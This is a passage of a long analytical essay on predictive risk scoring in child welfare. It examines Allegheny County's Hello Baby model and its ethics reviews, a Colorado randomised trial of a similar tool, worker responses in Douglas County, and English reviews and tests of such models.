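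Four in five Priority flags were false positives. The developers considered these errors "unlikely to be harmful" because the family would only receive an offer of help it did not need. They made a good case that the model targets help better than simpler rules do. Priority children were 22 times as likely as other children to enter care, compared with 3.6 times for the children of teenage mothers.

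The model was less successful at singling out the tragedies that had motivated the programme. The developers counted 93 children who died from violence, accidents or maltreatment, or nearly died from maltreatment. The developers' rates imply that about 21 of these children were in the Priority tier and about 50 in the Family Support tier. Most would therefore have qualified for extra help, but fewer than a quarter for the most intensive kind.

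The developers left out records of mental health treatment because the county holds them only for people with public insurance. County officials later wrote that they had "specifically focused on not making poverty a factor". Yet the 59 variables include whether private insurance paid for the birth, whether the mother received food assistance while pregnant and how long she had lived in public housing. These are closely related to poverty, though they don't measure it directly.

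Non-White children made up 27 percent of births and 56 percent of the Priority tier. Within that tier, 16 percent of non-White children later entered care, compared with 25 percent of White children. Other hardships, such as homelessness or a mother being jailed, were about equally common in the two groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues considered this fair because the tier brings a benefit. If being in the tier also brings closer official attention, non-White families bear more of that attention relative to their risk of removal.

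### Scoring without a call

Under the 2020 procedure, hospital staff tell new parents about Hello Baby and explain how to keep their information out of the model. A few weeks later the county mails them a card with the same information. Parents then have 20 days to opt out online or by phone. If they do nothing, the county runs the model on their records, including court cases, stays in homeless shelters and child protection referrals, some of them from the parents' own childhoods.

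In the county's first ethics review, Dare and Gambrill had called it "ethically significant" that the hotline tool scores families only after a call, so their approval did not automatically extend to Hello Baby, which scores families at birth. NCCPR (2019) accused the county of wanting to score families at birth all along. California's social services department had rejected this kind of scoring as unethical.

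The county commissioned two new reviews and held feedback sessions with groups including families, judges and civil liberties organisations (Allegheny County DHS, *Community Engagement*, 2020). The reviewers were Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, and Deborah Daro, a specialist in preventing child abuse at Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

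Veale's (2019) *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* is a draft dated 11 April 2019, seventeen months before the launch, so the county had ample time to act on it. Veale assessed a plan for one hospital, in which 240 families a year would receive the intensive services, but the programme later changed. Allegheny County DHS acknowledged the changes on its *What is Hello Baby?* page, updated in September 2023, and promised to post a revised draft "when available". The only ethics review devoted to the model was therefore still a draft about an earlier version of the programme.

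Daro had closer ties to the project. The developers cite a framework she co-wrote in 2010 as a model for Hello Baby's design, and the county later chose her employer, Chapin Hall, as one of two evaluators of the programme. She is not listed as an author on the results presented in 2026, and her review contained some pointed criticism. Still, a reviewer with no stake in the framework would have been a better choice.

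### Veale's 20 recommendations

Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) replies to each recommendation. The table sorts the replies by outcome, using later documents where they show what the county did. Numbers in brackets are Veale's.

| Outcome | What Veale recommended | What the county replied or did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Keep investing in outreach that uses no algorithm (1) | Existing services would continue |
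| Adopted | Pledge to use the model only for voluntary support (2) | Officials said they would never use its output in intake or investigations |
| Adopted | Create another way into the intensive services, based on clinical judgement (4) | Officials promised one in 2020 and had it running by 2023 |
| Adopted | Hide scores too low to qualify for any service (5) | The system that service staff use has no record of these families |
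| Adopted | Make any score kept for service staff as coarse as possible (7) | Staff see the service a family qualifies for, not a score |
| Adopted | Ask frontline workers how the model performs (18) | Officials agreed to seek feedback |
| Partly adopted | Explain to parents, on request, why the county chose them, and tell them they can ask (10) | The county tested wording and wrote a guide for staff |
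| Partly adopted | Let parents see all the data behind their score (11) | Officials pointed to a portal for service records |
| Partly adopted | Publish the model online (12) | The variables are public and the weights available on request |
| Partly adopted | Publish and maintain a description of the model (13) | The developers published one in 2020; the county's 2023 page lists no newer one |
| Partly adopted | Invite outside audits and peer-reviewed research, and list them (14, 15) | Researchers can apply for data; officials promised no list |
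| Partly adopted | Monitor how people use the scores (19) | Officials referred to general quality checks |
| Partly adopted | Avoid investment decisions that lead to over-reliance on scores (20) | Officials promised to use the model alongside clinical judgement |
| Deferred | Check whether scoring leads to excessive surveillance (3) | A "valid concern" for the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms to examine |
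| Deferred | Explore a binding public pledge against new uses (8) | Left to the Task Force |
| Deferred | Address discrimination beyond statistical fairness, with public participation (16, 17) | The developers had tested the model's fairness; the Task Force would inform further work |
| Not adopted | Delete scores that no procedure uses any longer (6) | The county keeps them permanently for research |
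| Not adopted | Publish a strategy for sharing the system responsibly with other governments (9) | Officials would keep sharing reports openly, but set no conditions |

Some of the adopted recommendations required no change to the county's plans. It already intended, for example, to make the services voluntary and to keep its other programmes. Veale's influence is clearest in the new way into the intensive services. In the plan he reviewed, the model was "the only gatekeeper", which would have shut out families with no local records and those who did not want the county to score them. By 2023, staff in hospitals, child welfare and publicly funded child care could refer a family with its consent. Parents could also apply themselves, though few did.

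### A pledge that nobody made

Veale's most important recommendation concerned function creep. He doubted that deleting scores would be enough, because anyone who kept the model and the records could run the model again and get the same scores.

Veale therefore wanted the county to commit publicly to a narrow set of uses, in a form as legally binding as possible. He thought outsiders should be able to challenge breaches and officials should have to announce any amendment. He did not specify a legal form, since he was not an American lawyer, but suggested that a contract or declaration might work.

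The county's record shows why a pledge was worth having. In his draft, Veale praised officials for withholding hotline scores from investigators. That same month, the county announced it would explore showing the scores to investigators' supervisors.

The county replied that the newly formed Task Force would examine "such issues". This answer was weak because the Task Force was an independent body hosted by the University of Pittsburgh and had no authority over the county. The Task Force's leader, David Hickton, had said before Hello Baby's launch that the group's suggestions would not bind local governments, according to Government Technology's *University Task Force to Study Bias in Government Algorithms*. County officials described their department as "a part" of the Task Force, but Dalton and a colleague sat only on its advisory panel and did not sign its report.

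GCN (2022), a news site for government technology staff, covered that report in March 2022. The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms made seven main recommendations:

- encourage public participation in proportion to a system's risk
- involve the public from the earliest plans through any later substantive changes
- use third-party reviews for higher-risk systems
- check planned purchases for algorithmic systems
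- publish a register of the systems in use
- avoid facial recognition
- evaluate whether the recommendations work

Involving the public in later changes would make it harder for an agency to quietly find new uses for a score. But none of the group's seven main recommendations would bind an agency to a stated purpose, and the group to which the county had handed Veale's proposal could not impose a pledge itself. Its members had also decided not to audit any particular system, and they used the hotline tool and a suspended police programme as their main local examples. On its 2023 page, the county lists policies and procedures for Hello Baby but no binding pledge. A department can usually rewrite its own policies, which is the problem Veale wanted to solve.

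Critics thought even a binding pledge would fail. NCCPR's *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022) describes a scenario in which a child dies and a caseworker says on television that the Hello Baby score would have changed the decision. Legislators and officials would then open the scores to investigators "with pride and fanfare", so having to announce the change would deter nobody. That is plausible, and no county pledge could stop a state legislature. But a pledge that outsiders could enforce would at least slow a county acting alone and give opponents time to respond. Neither the county's publications nor NCCPR's post reports that investigators have used a Hello Baby score.

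### Keeping the scores

In its 2020 reply, the county wrote under one heading that scores "will not be shared or retained" and under the next that it would permanently maintain the databases for everyone it scored. The first statement seems to refer to the system that service staff use, and the second to the data warehouse, which only analysts can open. A parent who read only the first would be misled about what the county keeps.

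Veale had allowed for keeping low scores separately if research required them, and the county's arrangement resembles that exception. Analysts need old scores to check whether the model still works and whether the services help, but they do not need them forever. The model predicts events before a child's third birthday, so the county could set a date a few years after that for deleting the scores or removing the names. As it stands, the database will eventually hold a risk score from birth for most young adults born in the county, and a future administration could use those scores just by changing the policy.

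### Who knows that a family scored high?

Taking part in the Priority tier can reveal a family's high score. The county conceded that a child protection caseworker might infer a family's risk from the services it used, but said that the other routes into the programme reduced this danger. They do so only if many families use them and staff cannot tell which route a family took.

County officials assured Daro that staff "won't know if the family was referred by the PRM" (the predictive risk model) or by a community partner. But in the methodology report published the same month, Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that the case-management system marks families the model selected, so that the supervisor and worker know. The county's 2023 update fits their account. In it, Tara Law, an outreach worker, says she receives names from the model and can see whether a hospital social worker referred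 the same family.

This matters because everyone who provides the services must by law report suspected abuse. Daro worried that knowing a family was high-risk would change how workers interpreted what they saw. She asked whether they would be "less forgiving of minor concerns" and more likely to report a parent who dropped out. The county promised to train workers to distinguish maltreatment from poverty, and called any such surveillance effect "trivial" based on a 2017 article. That article predates Hello Baby, so it cannot show how workers behave when they know a model has flagged a family.

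### Consent by doing nothing

Daro called the opt-out arrangement "passive consent". In the passage the county reproduced in its reply, she considered it appropriate only if the procedure involved minimal risk and obtaining written approval was not "practical or feasible". If no institutional review board, a committee that approves research on people, had endorsed the approach, the county would have to explain why it did not ask parents to opt in.

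The county answered that running the model "commits clients to nothing", since parents could still refuse the services, and added that it had no institutional review board. It addressed the risk of unwanted services but not the risks from a permanent score or its later uses, and it ignored Daro's condition about feasibility. Hospital staff already talk to parents about the model, so they could presumably ask for a signature. The county could also have asked a university's review board for an opinion.

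NCCPR concluded that Hello Baby was unethical by Daro's own criteria. Daro did not go that far, because she left room for the county to make its case. NCCPR's central point is correct, because the county never showed that asking for consent was impractical. But NCCPR is wrong that parents must mail the postcard back, since they can opt out online or by phone.

A better defence of scoring families without an opt-in is that many of the parents the programme exists to reach, who distrust officials or feel overwhelmed, might not sign a form in a maternity ward. One mother in the county's 2023 update declined services in hospital but accepted them when an outreach worker contacted her later. If the county could score only parents who had opted in, it might never have known to contact some families like hers. But this is a reason to think an opt-in would make the programme less effective, not that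 it would be impractical. The county could have measured the loss by trying an opt-in at one hospital.

In its update, the county did not report how many parents had opted out. It announced a new version of the model that does not need birth records, so that families could get help sooner. Contacting families sooner is hard to reconcile with waiting 20 days after sending a postcard, and officials did not explain how the opt-out would work under the new version.

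### From a planned trial to a before-and-after comparison

When Allegheny County applied for a grant to fund Hello Baby, it promised a randomised controlled trial of the Priority tier, with child removals as the main measure. In the version Veale reviewed, about 350 high-scoring babies a year would enter the trial. The county would offer the intensive services to 240 families but not to the other 110, who could still use everything available to the public.

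Veale recognised the ethical value of good evidence, but asked whether the county could get it without passing over 110 families it believed to be in great need. He reminded officials that a similar objection had helped to end the New Zealand study. He suggested two alternatives:

- compare high-scoring families at the pilot hospital with similar families at hospitals outside the scheme
- keep the trial, but let clinicians reassess families who used the universal services and offer intensive help to those who needed it

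Neither of Veale's alternatives was among his 20 numbered recommendations, and the county did not respond directly to either. It said only that the evaluation would balance rigour against the county's duty to serve as many families as funding allowed. Veale may have contributed to the trial being dropped, but both of his alternatives would have kept a comparison group.

The evaluators, from Chapin Hall and the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, instead compared children born before and after the launch. Their slides in Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby* (2024) describe a discrete-time hazard model. For each 30-day interval *t* after birth, such a model estimates

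h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t, X)

where T is the interval in which an event, such as a first investigation, occurs, and X stands for the characteristics that the evaluators take into account. The formula gives the chance of an investigation in that interval for a child who has not yet had one. The evaluators combined this with an interrupted time series, which checks whether rates after the launch depart from the earlier pattern.

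The evaluators counted every child born after the launch, whether or not the family took part. This is a strength, because parents who accept help may differ from those who refuse, and comparing the two groups would confuse the programme's effect with that difference. In early 2024 the evaluators still planned to build comparison groups as well. The results presented two years later rely on what they call "self-to-self" comparisons, which compare the county with its own past.

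In *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) reported statistically significant reductions in investigations and substantiated investigations, but no significant change in removals. They called this "strong evidence of a Hello Baby effect", but wrote that a stronger causal claim would require the improvement to last, "all else being equal".

Other conditions changed during this period too. The programme began six months into the pandemic, which changed how often doctors, relatives and child care staff saw young children. The county was also revising its hotline procedures, which directly affect how many referrals lead to an investigation. In 2023 it began offering services to families during investigations without first opening a case. If an improvement lasted, a temporary dip during the pandemic could not explain it, but a lasting change in how people report families or how screeners respond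 still could.

#### How large an effect could the programme have had?

The number of families who used the services limits what Hello Baby could have achieved. Lery and Benatar (2026), in *Hello Baby*, studied how the county ran the programme, using its records and interviews with staff and parents. By 2023, outreach staff had contacted 79 percent of Priority families. Of the families contacted, 41 percent enrolled, and 36 percent of those went on to use services such as case management. So the share of all Priority families who did so was about

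0.79 × 0.41 × 0.36 ≈ 0.12

The same calculation for the Family Support tier gives about 4 percent. In the developers' test data, the Priority tier accounted for 54 percent of removals and the Family Support tier for 43 percent. If the families who used services were typical of their tiers, and the services prevented every removal among them, total removals would fall by

(0.54 × 0.12) + (0.43 × 0.04) ≈ 0.08

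or about 8 percent. With roughly 13,000 births a year, that is about 19 removals before age three for each year's births. Any realistic effect would be smaller and hard to detect, so the result for removals is weak evidence that the programme fails. The limit would be higher if enrolling alone, or receiving a delivery of diapers, helped some families.

The same reasoning applies to investigations. Huhr and colleagues' conference abstract gives significance levels but not the size of the drop. If investigations fell by much more than the programme's reach could explain, something else probably caused part of the drop.

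The finding offers some reassurance about surveillance. If home visitors had been reporting large numbers of families, investigations should have risen. But so few families used the services that a rise among them could be too small to notice in the county-wide total. Counting the referrals made by Hello Baby workers would more directly test the concern that Veale and Daro both raised.

Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025), a request for state funding, accurately reports the fall in investigations and substantiated cases as a comparison with the period before the launch. But it also lists Hello Baby first among the initiatives to which the county "attributes recent progress in reducing out-of-home placements". The evaluators found no such effect. The programme was growing quickly by then, with 1,830 high-risk families enrolling in the 2024–25 financial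 year, so later results may differ.

The county could still get better evidence without denying anyone help. It introduced Hello Baby in one area, then another, and reached the whole county only in October 2022. Evaluators could therefore compare families in areas that already had the programme with similar families still waiting for it during the same months of the pandemic. They could also compare families who scored just above the cutoff for the Priority tier with those just below it, who have nearly the same risk but received different offers. This second comparison requires the old scores, which is the best argument for having kept them.

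## Colorado: a randomised trial of a similar tool

Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial of its hotline tool and dropped the one it had planned for Hello Baby. A county in Colorado ran one. From November 2020 to March 2022, its child protection workers could see a risk score for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. Marie-Pascale Grimon of Stockholm University and Christopher Mills of the University of Notre Dame used hospital records to compare what happened to the children in the two groups. Their paper, *Better Together?*, does not name the county but describes it as one of Colorado's largest and 92 percent white.

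The tool came from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the research group led by Rhema Vaithianathan. It closely resembles the second Allegheny model, including in the event it predicts and its 1-to-20 scale. It relies mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and uses no information about the current allegation, race, ethnicity or disability. No score requires anyone to investigate.

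### How the trial worked

Teams of about six workers met on weekday mornings to discuss new referrals. Someone read out the allegation, and one worker, usually the supervisor, looked the family up in the tool. The screen showed a score for each child if the family was in the treatment group, with the highest score most prominent, and no score if the family was in the control group. The team then talked until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

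Each family kept its original status if someone reported it again. Because households change, the researchers tied that status to the mother. Their final sample had 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Workers were free to ignore the score, but their notes record it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. The researchers compared the two groups as assigned, whether or not the team had looked, by estimating

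Y = δ₀ + δ₁A + γ + ε

Here Y is a child's later outcome, A is 1 if the team could see the score and 0 if it could not, δ₁ is the effect of making the score available, γ corrects for a fault in the randomisation, and ε covers everything else. Policy changes, which complicate the before-and-after studies in Pittsburgh, should affect both groups equally.

A coding error by the partner that ran the randomisation overwrote some assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. An attempt to fix the error moved 80 children from the control group to the treatment group and made some large sibling groups more likely to get a score. The two groups still looked alike at the start. But the main result is no longer statistically significant under the assumption about the children who switched groups that is least favourable to the tool.

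The trial was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, but a Princeton University centre funded it. By August 2020 the researchers had registered their plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, so readers can see where they later departed from the plan.

### Fewer injuries, with a wide margin of error

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which child protection staff do not write. They counted six kinds of visit, including visits for injuries, visits for emergencies that better care might have prevented, and visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment. They began counting 30 days after the referral so that a check-up prompted by an investigator would not be mistaken for new harm.

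| Outcome | Effect of making the score available | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits for injuries | 21 percent fewer | p = 0.068 |
| Index combining the six kinds of visit | 0.05 standard deviations lower | p = 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1 percent on the index | About 60 percent fewer | p = 0.004, but not planned in advance |
| Share of children investigated | Still about 30 percent | No detectable change |
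| Removals and repeat referrals | About the same | No detectable change |

A p-value of 0.068 means that if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time. The researchers' figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 43 percent fewer injury visits to 2 percent more. The estimate has shrunk since a January 2025 draft, which estimated a 29 percent reduction.

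The index gives a clearer result, but the researchers had not specified beforehand how to combine the six outcomes. They tried several methods, and most gave similar answers. A few children also have a large influence on the average. The worst 1 percent had index values between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean, and the tool seems to have kept about 20 children out of that group. If those children would otherwise have averaged about six standard deviations more harm, they would account for the whole effect. Child protection exists largely for children like these, so the finding matters, but a second trial could easily give a different answer.

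Two checks support the result. The researchers found no effect when a team tried to see the score but none was available. Total hospital visits also barely changed, so it is unlikely that families were simply avoiding hospitals.

### The result for Black children

Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool investigated about 69 percent of Black children and 27 percent of other children. Workers with the tool investigated about 32 and 30 percent, respectively. Taken at face value, these figures show that the tool almost eliminated a large disparity.

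However, the trial included only 170 Black children, or 3.6 percent of the sample. Some of these percentages come from groups as small as 23 children, where a different decision about one child would change the rate by four points. When the researchers used the analysis they had registered in advance, which treats the score as a scale instead of splitting it at the median, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. The 13-point reduction for Black children of all scores was not significant either.

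The estimates also suggest that differences in harm narrowed by more than half for Black, Hispanic and poorer children and for girls, but none of the four changes was statistically significant on its own. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but the researchers later traced it to a problem with a statistics command and corrected it.

*Colorado Trails* (2025), by the advocacy group NCCPR, predicts that wider use of such tools will worsen racial disparities in Colorado, where Black children's share of the foster care population is nearly triple their share of the child population. The trial's estimates suggest that the tool instead reduced racial disparities in investigations. They provide little evidence about removals, because only about 3 percent of children in the trial entered care, which would be five or six Black children if the same rate applied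 to them.

### Doing better without following the score

Workers who saw the scores did not investigate high-scoring children more often than workers who did not see them. With or without the tool, the investigation rate hardly rose with the score. This is less surprising given that the law requires workers to investigate some allegations and rules out investigating others, and that many high-scoring families had recently been investigated.

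The tool seems to have changed which children workers chose to investigate among those with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer somewhat less harm, although this result is also borderline. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6 percent when they did not. Teams with the tool also wrote about siblings and custody more often in their notes, and used words such as "new" and "prior" more. The gains came mostly in difficult referrals, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills conclude that the score summarised the family's history and so left workers freer to think about the current allegation.

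The trial's results cannot rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded teams to consider the family's past. A third group of teams, given a short written history and no score, would have tested this. If the history had worked as well as the score, the county could have had the same benefit without a prediction.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Where the workers' decision matched this rule, the control group shows the outcome. Where workers had investigated a child whom the rule would have passed over, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they set harm at

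max(y − R, H)

where y is the harm the child actually suffered, R is an assumed benefit from an investigation, and H is the lowest possible value. Even so, for realistic values of R, the algorithm alone did no better than workers who could see the score. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

The Colorado trial is relevant to Allegheny's high-risk protocol. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A rule forcing investigations at that level would therefore have added little once teams could see the score. The result supports Dare and Gambrill's condition that staff remain able to use their own judgement, at least where teams of six make the decision. A single screener might not use the score as well.

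### What workers said in Douglas County

Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, introduced an earlier version of the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, studied transcripts of 41 team meetings there, covering 207 referrals. Only some of the teams had access to the tool's scores.

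Workers accepted scores that matched their decisions and dismissed those in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually found a reason to discount it. One team screened out a referral despite its score of 19, because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

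Some of the reasons were mistaken. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the Douglas tool did not use criminal records. Everyone had received three hours of training, as in Allegheny, yet some admitted they had not read the materials. Allegheny's screeners said in a survey that they understood their score, but recordings like these would test that better.

The wider Douglas trial, by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, found modest effects. Eiermann and colleagues report that workers who had the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals. Larger effects were hard to detect because the trial randomised whole teams each morning, which gives fewer independent comparisons than randomising families, and because a family reported twice could fall into both groups. The modest result is therefore weak evidence that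 the tool makes no difference.

The timing of the score may also matter. Douglas teams looked at the score only after reaching a decision, whereas teams in the later trial saw it before their discussion. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how Douglas had tried both orders in a four-week pilot. One worry was that staff who saw a high score first would investigate without further thought. Showing the score last guarded against this but gave it little chance to influence the team's discussion.

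A third trial suggests that the effect also depends on who receives the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score during investigations. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. But referrals could have fallen partly because some children no longer lived at home. And if the score predicts removal, showing it to supervisors could help make the prediction come true.

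These results matter beyond the counties involved because the federal Administration for Children and Families now promotes such models in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026).

### An ethics review borrowed from Pittsburgh

Because the tools were similar, Douglas County's leaders relied on the ethics review that Dare and Gambrill had written for Allegheny and did not commission their own. Vaithianathan and colleagues list nine issues from that review with the county's answers. Many of the answers closely follow Allegheny's. On the request for protocols about relatives' information, for instance, the county refers back to its answer on consent, where it says that it owns the data. The county makes no promise in response to the reviewers' warning against cutting resources.

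Douglas did follow one condition more closely than Allegheny had. It promised that the tool would never override professional judgement, and had no mandatory rule that contradicted this.

The borrowed review could not address what was different about Douglas. The model used records of public benefits, in a county where only 3.7 percent of people were poor. Families who claim benefits there have records that most of their neighbours do not. Dare and Gambrill had also based their argument about consent on the idea that staff could already find the same information. The county said that the tool accessed no additional data, but the methodology report's description of what teams consulted mentions only child welfare and court records. A local reviewer could have asked whether the teams also had access to benefit records.

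Although Vaithianathan and colleagues present the trial as part of an "evidence-based and ethical approach", there is little sign that the review led to it. Dare and Gambrill had called for continuing monitoring but not for randomisation, and Allegheny declined to randomise after receiving the same advice. Consultation with staff had a clearer effect. Workers tried the tool on past referrals about three months before launch and gave feedback during the pilot, and the Colorado county then decided when teams would see the score.

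The research ethics boards at both researchers' universities approved the analysis of the later trial. Such approval covers how a study is conducted, not whether a county should score families at all. Grimon and Mills say that workers contributed to the tool's design, but mention no ethics review of the tool and no consultation with families.

Larimer County, which may or may not be the unnamed trial county, was testing a similar tool in April 2022 and planned to show families their scores if it went ahead with the tool. Thad Paul, a manager there, considered it unethical not to share the scores. "It's their life and their history," he said in an Associated Press story carried by Medical Xpress (2022).

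### What a trial can settle and what needs a review

Dare and Gambrill had evidence that the Allegheny tool predicted removals better than the alternatives, but none that it would make children safer. A trial can test whether a tool does that, and the Colorado result supports the claim, though not conclusively. If injuries had risen, the main argument for the tool would have failed, even if it predicted removals well.

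Hospital records do not show whether families would consent to being scored. In the trial county, families whom workers screened out often never learned that anyone had reported them, let alone that a computer had scored them. Some might object strongly if they knew. The trial also provided little evidence about surveillance beyond the number of investigations, because the system scored control families too and only hid the scores from the teams.

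An experiment could partly settle whether to use old records. Researchers could randomise between a model that includes them and one that does not, and measure the difference in injuries. The decision would be easy if dropping the records caused no additional injuries. If it led to a few more, someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable in order to stop holding a parent's distant past against the family. Outsiders could not fully take part in that debate in Colorado, because the county and the developers had agreed not to disclose which variables the final model used. A reviewer could have objected to that agreement before launch.

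The researchers' cost-benefit calculation also leaves out privacy and families' experience of being investigated. They multiply 20 fewer maltreated children by $62,500 in public costs per child, and compare the result, $1.25 million, with the cost of building and running the tool for two years, about $280,000. A reviewer involved early could have asked the researchers to interview families as well, or to run the trial somewhere with enough Black children to test the effect on racial disparities.

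### Was it wrong to hide the score from some teams?

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services and its reviewers held that failing to use a more accurate tool is an ethical problem. By that standard, the Colorado trial had an ethical problem, because it withheld the score from the teams deciding about 2,098 children. In hindsight, some of those children probably suffered harm that showing the teams the score would have helped to prevent.

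But nobody knew that in 2020. The tool's accuracy was established, but its effect on children was not, and the first Stanford evaluation in Pittsburgh had found only modest benefits. Researchers generally consider it acceptable to randomise when there is real doubt about which option is better. Control families lost no service, and their teams could still look up nearly all the information behind the score. If these tools do harm, as some critics expect, the control group was protected from it. Introducing the tool for everyone at once would also have been an experiment on families, with less chance of learning from it.

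Hiding the scores is harder to defend, because the system had rated some control children as very high risk and the people deciding whether to visit them could not see this. The New Zealand study raised the same problem, although in Colorado someone had at least reported each child and a team was discussing the case. Revealing only the highest scores would have protected some of these children, but it would have made it impossible to learn whether the tool helped those at greatest risk. An independent monitor with access to the hospital data and the power to end the trial early would have been a reasonable compromise.

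Withholding a score is easiest to justify if the county will use the trial's results. In Colorado, the county made the tool available for all referrals when the trial ended in March 2022. The hospital records in the study run to June, so the researchers could not yet have had their full results on injuries. An ethics review could have required the county to wait for those results.

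## Tools that were stopped or refused: England, Japan, Illinois, Oregon and California

The agencies in Pittsburgh and Colorado went ahead with their tools, but others dropped similar ones or decided not to start. Cancelling an automated system is not unusual in government. Redden, Brand and colleagues studied 61 cancelled projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe for *Automating Public Services* (2022), according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022). In child welfare, England has the fullest record, because one organisation commissioned both an ethics review and a test of the models.

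### England: a review that asked whether to start at all

Local councils run child protection in England, and by 2019 several were trying out predictive tools. What Works for Children's Social Care, which gathers evidence for social workers and policymakers, commissioned an ethics review with money from the Department for Education. The reviewers came from the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI, and the Rees Centre at the University of Oxford, which studies children's social care. What Works asked them whether it is ethical to use machine learning in children's social care and, if so, under what circumstances. It did not ask them to approve or reject a particular tool.

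*Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (Leslie, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) drew on existing research and ethical codes, a meeting with 31 professionals and other interested parties, and a workshop with ten family members who had experience of the system. Leslie and colleagues separated the question "Should we be doing this?" from "Can we do this right?" and did not assume that the answer to the first was yes. They started from the conditions in which a model would have to work, whereas Dare and Gambrill, in their review for Allegheny County, had started from the mistakes that staff already make. They examined three possible obstacles: squeezed public budgets, the readiness of councils and families, and social inequality.

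Leslie and colleagues assessed readiness using research on why new practices succeed or fail in health and social care. A new tool is more likely to work if, for example, staff have manageable workloads, managers welcome change, outside experts stay on after the initial training, and the people affected help to shape it. They concluded that English social care fell well short of these conditions. They saw "significant challenges to the feasibility" of using models responsibly in decisions about individual families, and warned that premature projects could harm those families. But they thought deliberate effort could remove most of the obstacles.

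They also argue that a model must "reproduce and reinforce" patterns of poverty and discrimination to predict well. Both are closely associated with contact with social services, so the records that best predict an official intervention are often signs of disadvantage. They suggest using the data to study why families come to need social care, and choosing outcomes that describe families doing well.

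The first half of that claim is sound, since a model trained on unequal records will usually give unequal scores. But "reinforce" is too strong as a general rule, because the racial gap in Pittsburgh's investigations seems to have narrowed a little even though the tool's scores were unequal.

The first of the review's eight recommendations was for national rules on how councils design and use such models, as family members at the workshop had requested. They had also stressed consent, and the third recommendation was for councils to involve families, with their consent, from start to finish. Four years later, the government published its *Ethics triage self-assessment tool to identify risks* (2024), which recommends that councils make 25 assessments before they begin developing an analytics tool. This timing fits the reviewers' view that "should we?" is the first question to ask. But councils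 assess their own projects and can choose not to, so the tool falls well short of a national mandate.

The review had no formal power. In the University of Oxford's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children's social care*, Holmes, who directed the Rees Centre, said she hoped it would help ethics to "feature in discussions and decisions".

### England: a pass mark set before the test

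What Works was also building its own models. Its executive director, Michael Sanders, and his colleague Vicky Clayton appear in the ethics review's acknowledgements and co-wrote the report on the model tests. The tests ran for 18 months and the results came out in September 2020, so testing must have begun well before the ethics review appeared that January. The models therefore did not have to pass the review before they were tested. This is easier to defend than it would be for a live tool, because the models scored only old cases and no social worker acted on the results.

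Four councils in different parts of England each supplied three to seven years of records. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all. One was whether a child whose case the council had closed without action would come back within a year and then need a protection plan or enter care. Others concerned cases already open, or families who had finished a voluntary programme of early help. The researchers tested several designs for each outcome, and some designs also used the text of social workers' reports.

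Before starting, they decided that a model would count as a success if its average precision exceeded 0.65. To calculate this, one ranks the children from highest to lowest estimated risk and works down the list:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Pₖ is the share of the top k children who went on to have the outcome, and Rₖ is the share of all children with the outcome who appear in that top k. A perfect ranking gives 1, while a random one gives roughly the proportion of children who have the outcome, which here was between 2 and 17 percent.

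None of the models passed. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) counts 24 models, although Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* describes four for each of the eight outcomes, which would make 32. On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding the text of reports improved predictions for some outcomes and worsened them for others, which surprised Sanders, who had found text useful in an earlier study of one borough. He suspected that staff turnover and changes in practice make old reports an unreliable guide to new ones.

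In an invented council with 10,000 cases, 500 go on to have the outcome. At those averages, the model flags 250 children, 100 of them correctly and 150 wrongly, and misses the other 400 who have the outcome. Flagging nobody would again give slightly higher overall accuracy, 95 percent against 94.5. University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*, a summary of a later talk by Sanders, gives the threshold as "65% accuracy", but a test of accuracy would have been far easier to pass.

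Clayton and colleagues advised councils to ask whether a tool's predictions were "really any better than guessing". By these figures they were, since picking 250 children at random from the invented council would find about 12 of the 500, while the model finds 100. The better-supported criticisms are that the models missed most children at risk and that a low score might discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

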